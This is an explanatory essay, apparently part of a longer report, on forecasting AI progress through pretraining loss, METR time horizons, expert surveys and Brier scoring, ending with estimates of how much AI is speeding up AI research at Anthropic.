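*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives a reason to expect slower improvement. Developers first used little computing power for reinforcement learning and could increase it quickly until it matched pretraining. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the computing power used for pretraining. Raising it a hundredfold makes the two equal but only doubles the total. Another hundredfold increase would make the total about 50 times larger, so once the two are equal, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the company's supply of chips. The essay suggests that if the acceleration ended there, it would have put time horizons less than a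 year ahead of their longer trend.

The data so far suggest both a single jump and a faster pace. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best ECI score became 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's later *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible trend lines by how well they predicted later models. On three of four measures, reasoning models showed both a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, an index based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data. WeirdML is a coding test where models get five attempts and no outside tools. The other three measures mostly test mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works especially well.

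Progress also hasn't sped up as often as it may seem. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread with newer comments, points out that the slope of each company's ECI trend roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale reasoning training later. If so, a forecaster shouldn't expect a third acceleration on the basis of these two.

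There was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026. An internal Anthropic model scored 175.8 in August and another scored 186.3 in November, a gain of 10.5 points in three months, compared with Epoch's frontier trend of 16.6 points a year. But the base models were also improving, so the gain doesn't show how much reinforcement learning still contributes.

Longer reasoning also has diminishing returns. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, its charts showed accuracy on a mathematics contest rising roughly with the logarithm of the computing power spent on thinking. Each gain of the same size therefore took several times as much computing power as the last. Cheaper tokens make longer reasoning affordable, but users still have to wait longer for the answer.

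### Did pretraining hit a wall?

In late 2024, news reports described disappointing results from larger base models at OpenAI and other companies. Ilya Sutskever, who had championed scaling at OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At a conference that December, he said that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet. The release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm the plateau. The model cost developers many times as much to use as GPT-4o but was only modestly better at most tasks.

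OpenAI's loss record shows that critics were right about its products. The loss was about 0.91 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 0.902 for o3 in 2025, and Mowshowitz notes that even GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was little different.

But GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 shows that pretraining could still produce a better predictor. OpenAI got more for its money by training older base models to reason, so it had little incentive to sell a larger one. In 2026, the loss began to fall quickly. Raschka considers this confirmation that pretraining never plateaued and was merely "boring" compared with reinforcement learning. That fairly describes what was possible, but for about three years most of OpenAI's customers were using base models that had hardly improved.

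The forecast that AI progress would stall was wrong even during those years, because it extrapolated from only one input. Scores rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, and almost none of that gain came from pretraining. When someone claims that a method can't produce further gains, a forecaster should ask what else developers could improve and how much they have spent on it so far.

### How far to trust the 2026 acceleration

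In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed OpenAI's figures for METR by fitting two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range as 4 to 10 times. Steady growth in resources should have flattened the curve, as in the table of tenfold increases, so the change needs an explanation.

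Part of it could come from the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its set of held-out code is small. The small size matters less when comparing models, because every model predicts the same text and an unusually easy sample lowers all their losses. A bigger worry is that the sample is all code from one company. Developers have been training models more heavily on code, so newer models may have improved less on other kinds of text.

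Ivanov measured open models' losses on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all published after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and using code instead of web text made little difference to the estimated link between loss and ability. But open models may not be a good guide to OpenAI's, and Ivanov didn't test whether OpenAI's acceleration appears on other text.

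OpenAI also changed its list of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for it. If the new tokens are longer, the same code contains fewer of them and each is harder to guess, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. If the new list needed 3% fewer tokens, for example, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.877 on GPT-4's scale, and the apparent plateau between the two models would become a clear improvement. The change of tokens can't explain the steep fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed the list again.

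Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

Anthropic's loss curve provides an independent comparison with OpenAI's. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that only the shapes of the curves are comparable, because the companies use different data and units. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November, its best unreleased model had reached 0.225, a fall of about 0.043 a year. The loss of released models had fallen less, so the acceleration was at most about twofold, compared with sevenfold at OpenAI.

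The difference suggests that much of the sudden change was specific to OpenAI. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used chips it hadn't been able to use well before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research, which fits the timing of the change. gw isn't certain of this explanation but thinks it should be the default. The main alternative is that research has become faster, perhaps because AI now does some of it.

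These explanations lead to different forecasts. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.041 a year on average. If 2026 was mostly a release of delayed progress, that average is a better guide than either of METR's two rates. Starting from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, the predictions for November 2027 are:

| Assumed yearly fall | Predicted log-perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| 0.022, the rate before February 2026 | 0.74 |
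| 0.041, the average since GPT-4 | 0.72 |
| 0.156, the rate since February 2026 | 0.61 |

The slowest rate already looks wrong, because OpenAI's internal model had reached 0.732 by November 2026. The fastest rate can't last for many years, because it would bring the loss to zero in about five years, and no model can predict text perfectly. A loss between 0.61 and 0.72 seems reasonable for a model released in late 2027, and the Anthropic comparison is a reason to expect the upper half of that range. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against the computing power used in training, which would help to distinguish gains due to larger scale from gains due to better methods.

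Developers could also decide not to use all the computing power, data and algorithms they have. Pachocki has proposed common limits based on loss, which companies wouldn't cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. A binding limit would change these forecasts, while a delay of weeks would have little effect on them.

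### From loss to abilities

Even with a perfect forecast of the loss, an employer wouldn't know what the model can do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

One reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens, and any particular ability is irrelevant to most of them. Suppose a new skill affects one token in 10,000 and raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by only ln(90)/10,000, or 0.00045, which is about a fiftieth of the fall in one of OpenAI's slow years.

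Tests can also hide gradual progress. On a multiple-choice question, a model may raise the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30%, but it still gets no credit if it assigns 35% to a wrong answer. A small further improvement then makes the right answer the most probable, and the score jumps. To predict such a jump, a forecaster has to know how much probability the model assigns to the wrong answers, which the loss on ordinary text doesn't show.

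Pretraining loss tracks task performance more closely when little else changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models of different sizes performed about equally well if they had the same pretraining loss. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold. But the researchers used the same training text, tokenization and model design throughout, whereas companies change all of these between generations. Researchers can find a threshold only after a model has crossed it.

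Forecasters can also skip the loss and predict benchmark scores directly from the training budget. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests follows a simple power law if the ratio of tokens to weights stays fixed. For example, a model with 50% accuracy has a negative log of 0.69. If each tenfold increase in the budget reduces that number by 40%, accuracy rises to 66% and then to 78%. Their method extrapolated better than earlier ones, but it needs a test on which smaller models already have some success. It also doesn't account for changes in post-training, such as the one between GPT-4o and o3.

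Anthropic's 2026 figures suggest that a forecast based on loss can work well over a short range. Between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.013 and the ECI score rose by 9.5 points, or 7.3 points for each 0.01 drop in loss. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November had a loss 0.012 lower than Fable 5.2's, so the same ratio predicts a score of 188.2. It actually scored 186.3. The three earlier Sonnet models had almost identical losses, so the ratio would have predicted almost no improvement, but the score rose by 10.5 points.

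At OpenAI, even the recent relationship is unstable. 机器之心 reports that METR found an acceleration in pretraining loss but no matching one in the ECI. METR has since suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. For instance, a model with a better base might gain less from thinking longer, so its final score would rise less than expected from its loss. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

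The loss may also become less informative if regulators or companies set limits on it. Kaplan points out that developers could make a base model's loss look worse without harming the finished product, for example by changing how they end pretraining. Customers don't choose a product by its base model's loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by doing this. Making a model look worse on the ECI is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results.

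A forecast from resources is therefore most useful for judging whether the next generation of models will improve by a lot or a little, but it can't settle whether an agent will be able to handle a law firm's contracts in 2028. Developers could make such predictions more testable by publishing a model's expected loss, and its expected scores on a few named tasks, before training it. After several generations, outsiders could see which abilities the loss predicts well.

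## Forecasting from trends and from expert judgement

Forecasters who can't predict a model's abilities from its loss can instead extrapolate from past trends in those abilities. Most people use METR's time horizons for this. Forecasters can also ask experts. Both methods now have a track record that we can check.

### Extending a time horizon

If a horizon starts at H₀ hours and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

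H = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

In November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A year contains 3.33 such doublings, which multiply the horizon by 10.1, so the forecast for November 2027 is about 270 hours. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, a year contains only 1.71 doublings and the forecast is about 90 hours.

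The same formula gives the time needed to reach a target:

t = d × log₂(target/H₀).

If a month of full-time work is 167 hours and a year is 2,000, the forecasts are:

| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2027 | Reaches one work month | Reaches one work year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 months | 270 hours | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 7 months | 90 hours | June 2028 | July 2030 |

If the starting point of 27 hours is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the size of error that ErnestScribbler considered, every date moves by only about four months, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings at 3.6 months each. Using the wrong doubling time moves the work-month date by nine months and the work-year date by 21, because that error grows with the distance to the target.

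The work-year dates are also based on the assumption that a year-long task is a harder version of a day-long one, which Cotra doubts. Several people can divide up a month-long software project, but they can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly into such tasks might take two months. But it might work for many software projects, and agents would then reach the later targets sooner than the trend suggests.

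### Why the doubling time has changed

METR's original study, now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it compared the old and new results over three periods. The last column uses the revised doubling times to extend Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours by one year, from November 2025 to November 2026:

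| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Forecast for November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 93 hours |

The choice of period affects the estimated doubling time most. On the revised tasks, starting in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts it by more than half, because that leaves out the slower early years. The new tasks had a smaller effect. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the revised set probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time measured from 2019 didn't change, partly because METR reused the old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

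News reports give a doubling time of about four months for METR's original chart, which is close to the 131-day figure. The November estimate of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, comes from newer models and harder tasks. METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fit had included a penalty term, so it hadn't found the values that best matched the data.

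The actual outcome for the forecasts in the last column was 27 hours. The trend since 2024 gave the least accurate forecast, although it used the most recent data. It covers fewer models and a shorter period, so one unusually good release can change its slope a lot.

This test isn't perfectly fair, because METR measured the 27-hour horizon on different tasks. If horizons grew tenfold in a year, a 27-hour horizon now implies a 2.7-hour horizon a year earlier, about half of what METR reported for Claude Opus 4.5. The new tasks may be harder for models than old tasks that take people equally long. But anyone predicting METR's next published figure has to allow for such changes. The published figures grew about fivefold in the year, and another fivefold rise would give about 140 hours in November 2027.

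Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. In a November 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, ErnestScribbler changed how the human times entered the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If all the times are too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, but the growth rate stays the same.

METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. This has not been tested, but ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 6.5 doublings longer. If the hardest tasks really take twice as long, the difference would be about 7.5 doublings, and the doubling time would be 13% shorter.

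### Choosing a curve

The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant, which the data can't establish. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable curves fit METR's revised results about equally well but lead to very different forecasts.

Epoch AI found a steeper trend for reasoning models after trying eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to early results, checked the predictions against later models, then added another result and repeated the test. On individual measures, several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well as separate lines for reasoning and other models, so Epoch couldn't give a precise rate of growth. Its main test covered predictions only six months ahead, so it provides little evidence about which curve to trust for 2030.

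Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check, because the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. The 3.6-month doubling time is therefore a poor basis for forecasts about contracts or customer service. Even in OpenAI's own research work, the success rates implied that the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, and Naam's comparison suggests that the 80% horizon grew even more slowly.

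Comparing the 50% and 80% horizons can also help identify noise. In early 2026, people commenting on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the newest 50% estimates had jumped while the 80% estimates stayed on their earlier trend. The two had usually risen together, so part of the jump was probably measurement error.

### Ability has no equal units

To say that AI progress is accelerating, we need to measure it in units that are the same size all along the scale. Degrees Celsius are like this, since going from 5 °C to 6 °C is the same amount of warming as going from 25 °C to 26 °C. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no measure of AI ability has units like this. Someone who scores six out of ten on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores four, but is not 50% better.

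The choice of scale can change how progress appears. It looks fairly close to a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while METR's time horizons curve steeply upwards. Lewis considers these essentially the same trend plotted on different vertical axes. If each hour of horizon were an equal unit of ability, the increase from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 for Claude Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined.

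The steps are unequal in METR's data, for example, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. The best models' horizons crossed this range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which had a one-hour horizon. Some of the acceleration in METR's chart around 2024 may therefore come from the tasks. But this doesn't explain the growth since then, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

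Epoch's index has a related problem, because people design benchmarks to distinguish between current models. If new benchmarks cover a wider range of difficulty each year, real acceleration could look like steady progress, and so could a slowdown if they cover a narrower range. The statistical method can correct for this, but only by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve as ability rises. Lewis doubts that assumption. He adds that the 2024 acceleration in both Epoch's index and METR's horizons may reflect a shared measurement problem, in which case the two charts don't confirm each other.

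A scale with equal units may still not measure what we care about. Chess ratings, for example, accurately predict how often one player beats another. But an engine that never loses to a person isn't infinitely better at chess, because part of its advantage is that it never blunders.

Lewis is right that benchmark results can't show how many times better one model is than another. But they usually rank models correctly, and they can support a forecast about a defined result by a certain date, such as "by November 2027, a public model will complete half of METR's 90-hour tasks." An employer can avoid most of the difficulty by forecasting something that matters in itself, such as the share of invoices an agent processes without correction. If that share rises from 20% to 40%, the agent handles twice as many invoices without correction, whether or not it is twice as able.

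### Surveys of AI researchers

When no trend covers a question, forecasters often turn to experts. In the best-known surveys, the AI researcher Katja Grace and co-authors ask people who have published at leading AI conferences when they expect various milestones to arrive. The main milestone is high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person gives several dates or probabilities. Grace and co-authors use these to estimate a full range of possible dates for each person, then combine the ranges to find the year by which the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving.

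Their first survey, in 2016, had 352 responses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives its result as 2061 and the 2023 survey's as 2047. Grace and co-authors had run another survey in 2022, and its date was 13 years later than the 2023 one. ChatGPT came out between the two. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from 2019. This table adds a 2026 panel:

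| Year of survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | 24 |

The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, as well as superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. In April and May 2026, it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The rows therefore measure somewhat different things.

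The expected date was 24 years away in both 2023 and 2026, despite the progress made between those years. Earlier research found that people tend to place AGI about 15 to 25 years in the future whenever they are asked. The move from 2061 to 2047 could therefore be a response to evidence or a return to that habit. Surveying the same people repeatedly can help distinguish these explanations. In the 2019 survey, the 49 people who had also answered in 2016 hadn't significantly changed their forecasts, but a real change could easily go undetected in such a small group.

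Poll results also depend on who answers. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reviews an earlier set of polls in which the groups of AGI specialists gave the earliest dates. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, but researchers with other interests may follow the evidence less closely, so it isn't obvious which group's forecasts are more reliable.

Experts disagree a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reports the panel's first results, found that about half of the total variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A median date alone doesn't show how much experts disagree or how uncertain each of them is.

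### How wording changes the answer

Grace and co-authors asked some of the researchers in the 2023 survey when every task could be automated, and others when every occupation could be. The forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the answers should have been similar because occupations consist of tasks. People may picture a set of technical problems when asked about tasks, and a surgeon or a teacher when asked about occupations. A reader's impression of what AI researchers believe will therefore depend heavily on which date they see.

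Forecasts also depend on whether researchers name a year and ask for the probability, or name a probability and ask for the year. A consistent person who gives a 30% chance by 2040 should name 2040 when asked for the year by which the chance reaches 30%. In practice, people who are given years tend to make later forecasts. Both Grace's first survey and the 2019 survey showed a difference, but researchers still don't know which version is more accurate.

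The 2026 panel's 2050 date assumes that AGI will exist before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, the median forecasts were a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the last two forecasts, in about 2057. This year is approximate because the forecasts are medians of separate answers, but leaving out the condition makes the panel sound about seven years more optimistic.

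The panel also settles the AGI question by whether a majority of its members agree that AGI exists. People who predict that 20% of the panel will choose a scenario are forecasting the panel's answers, not giving that scenario a 20% chance of happening. The Forecasting Research Institute misreported one of its early results because of this kind of question, and corrected it after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* objected.

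Numbers included in a question can influence the answer too. A survey of forecasts for 2025 gave the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI figure was several months old. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, many people seem to have doubled or tripled the number they were given. Tripling a more current figure of $6.4 billion would have given only about $19 billion, so the outdated number explains only a small part of the error.

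### Testing forecasters on nearer questions

No one can score a forecast for 2047 yet, but some forecasting questions resolve within a few years. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), who made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress.

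The survey for 2025 had 421 participants, mostly people early in their careers who expected rapid progress. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were much closer:

| Benchmark | Score at time of forecast | Median forecast | Score at end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
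| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

They predicted very large increases on all five and were almost exactly right on two. On Cybench, some hadn't extended the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because these might suggest a dangerous ability. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later. A good forecast for next year's benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about the next twenty years.

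The same people did worse on questions outside the benchmarks. They underestimated revenue, and they expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when the true figure was about 0.6%. These questions had less past data to extrapolate from, and the answers depended on customers and voters as well as on models.

### The Brier score

To compare forecasters, we need to score probabilities. The most common measure is the Brier score:

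Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)².

N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

The 2025 survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of its models' risk in several areas. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for the models' autonomy. All three ratings rose, so the errors are

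(0.60 − 1)² = 0.16, (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 and (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12.

The average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, even though two of the three forecasts were on the correct side of 50%. The 30% forecast accounts for almost two-thirds of the total. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, and these three were closely related.

Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 by saying 70%. Saying 100% to sound confident gives an expected score of 0.30, and saying 50% to be safe gives 0.25.

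For comparison, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that the median forecast scored 0.111 for superforecasters and 0.145 for the public on a set of general forecasting questions. The public's average forecast did worse, at 0.159, because a few extreme answers affect an average more than a median. Scores are comparable only on the same questions, since anyone can get close to zero on questions with nearly certain answers.

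### Misses in both directions

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast METR's best 50% horizon at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and would reach somewhat under 20 hours if it doubled slightly less than twice a year. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours to allow for a possible acceleration, and gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40.

The forecast soon looked too low. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in February, halfway to Cotra's median after little more than a month. The model had also solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once, though only four of them reliably. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure them.

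By November, METR's figure was 27 hours. The January forecast was therefore very close, and the revision was much too high unless the new tasks understate the models' ability by a factor of almost four. We can score the January forecast by turning it into three yes-or-no questions:

| Horizon longer than | Probability in January | Outcome | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 hours | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
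| 24 hours | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| 40 hours | 20% | No | 0.04 |

The average is 0.11. The March guess had no stated probability, but it would score 0.36 if we read it as 60%. Cotra had good reasons to revise upwards, including software projects on which agents had done better than expected from their horizons. But the February estimate was very uncertain, and a measurement that uncertain should usually move a forecast only part of the way towards it.

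In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, because companies were greatly increasing reinforcement learning. Such progress might have brought time horizons to eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, which is 1.8 doublings short. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. METR's estimate passed eight hours about six months later, with Claude Opus 4.6. Greenblatt had treated eight hours by August as a possibility, so it would be unfair to score it as a firm prediction.

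Expecting a slowdown has been risky too. In early 2026, the main essay in *METR Time Horizons* predicted that doubling times would return towards seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of companies' computing power. METR's November estimate was 3.6 months, almost the same as the 3.5 months the essay started from. There was no clear slowdown in 2026, though the prediction also covers 2027.

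The expert panel was too cautious over a much shorter period. In spring 2026, when METR's best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, the panel forecast what it would be at the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. By November, the 80% horizon was probably between five and six hours.

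The median expert also expected models to reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Eight hours is 0.57 doublings from 5.4 hours, so models would get there in about two months at the faster doubling time and four at the slower one. Both medians are probably too late, unless METR's next set of tasks lowers the estimates.

In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. It happened in 2026. The forecast's Brier score is a respectable 0.16, but that score doesn't reflect how early the event came. If the chance were the same each year until the event happened, 60% over 15 years would be about 6% a year, so the median expert would have considered such an early result very unlikely. When a question has a distant deadline, forecasters should also give probabilities for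 earlier dates.

Broad groups of experts have usually underestimated what AI would be able to do. People who already expected rapid progress predicted benchmark scores more accurately. When they overestimated progress, it was usually because they expected a jump or reacted strongly to one new result. Forecasts of revenue and public opinion had larger errors, in both directions. For most purposes, it is best to start from a trend several years long and allow for some acceleration, as Cotra did in January.

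For November 2027, that suggests a median of about 140 hours for METR's best published 50% horizon, with a 20% chance of less than 90 hours and a 20% chance of more than 270. Anyone using this forecast should decide in advance how to handle another change to METR's tasks, since the January 2026 revision alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

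## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

The forecast of about 140 hours for METR's best time horizon in November 2027 extends a trend that came mostly from human work. AI companies now use their models for much of that work. If each better model speeds up the research that leads to the next, progress could keep accelerating beyond the old trend. But if something AI can't accelerate limits that research, progress could speed up once and then continue at the new pace.

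### The loop and what could slow it

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. Designing an experiment includes writing its code, which agents already do well. When the code takes hours instead of days, researchers can test ideas they would once have skipped. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. More experiments lead to better algorithms, which produce a stronger model from the same computing power. That model can then do more of the next round of research.

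Computing power for experiments could limit this loop. Agents may write the code for fifty experiments in an afternoon, but the company can run only as many as its chips allow. Someone also has to choose which experiments to run and interpret confusing results, and agents have been weak at both.

Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose the first generation of models takes a year to develop and each later one needs 50% more research effort than the last. The time each generation takes then depends on how much the previous one sped up research:

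| Each generation makes research | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times as fast | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| 1.5 times as fast | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.3 times as fast | 12 months | 13.8 months | 16 months | 18.4 months |

AI helps the researchers in every row, but progress keeps accelerating only in the first row. Evidence that AI speeds up research therefore isn't enough to predict an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement brings the next one sooner.

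### Why doubling one part doesn't double the whole

Suppose a research project takes ten days: four for writing code, four for running the experiment and two for choosing the idea and interpreting the result. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the project takes eight days and is only 1.25 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would still take six days. In general, if a part of the work takes a share s of the time and becomes k times as fast, the whole becomes

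1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the other direction, from a doubling of overall progress to the speed-up that researchers would need. In Cotra's model, progress comes from more computing power for training and from better algorithms. Suppose each contributes half and AI speeds up only the algorithms. To double the total, algorithms must improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labor, so researchers have to work 3² = 9 times as fast. The same steps give these results for other rates of progress:

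| Overall progress | Improvement in algorithms | Researchers' work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast | 2.6 times as fast |
| 1.7 times as fast | 2.4 times as fast | 5.8 times as fast |
| 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 9 times as fast |
| 3 times as fast | 5 times as fast | 25 times as fast |

Cotra estimates that research would initially have to speed up four- to ninefold to double progress. The required speed-up would perhaps be tenfold by now, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra considers these figures very uncertain.

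Faster coding alone can't produce a ninefold speed-up. In the ten-day project, the researcher's own work takes six days. To become nine times as fast, the researcher would have to do all of it, including the two days of choosing and interpreting, in two-thirds of a day.

The two calculations also treat scarce computing power differently. The ten-day project includes an experiment that takes four days to run, so however much help the researchers get, the project can become at most 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's formula has no such limit, because it assumes that researchers can always get more out of the same chips by working faster. Much of the disagreement about dates comes from different views about which assumption is closer to the truth.

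### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure the effect on a whole company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did it. For eleven weeks from 12 August, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal benchmark scores and its data on computing power, headcount and use of AI, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

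Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

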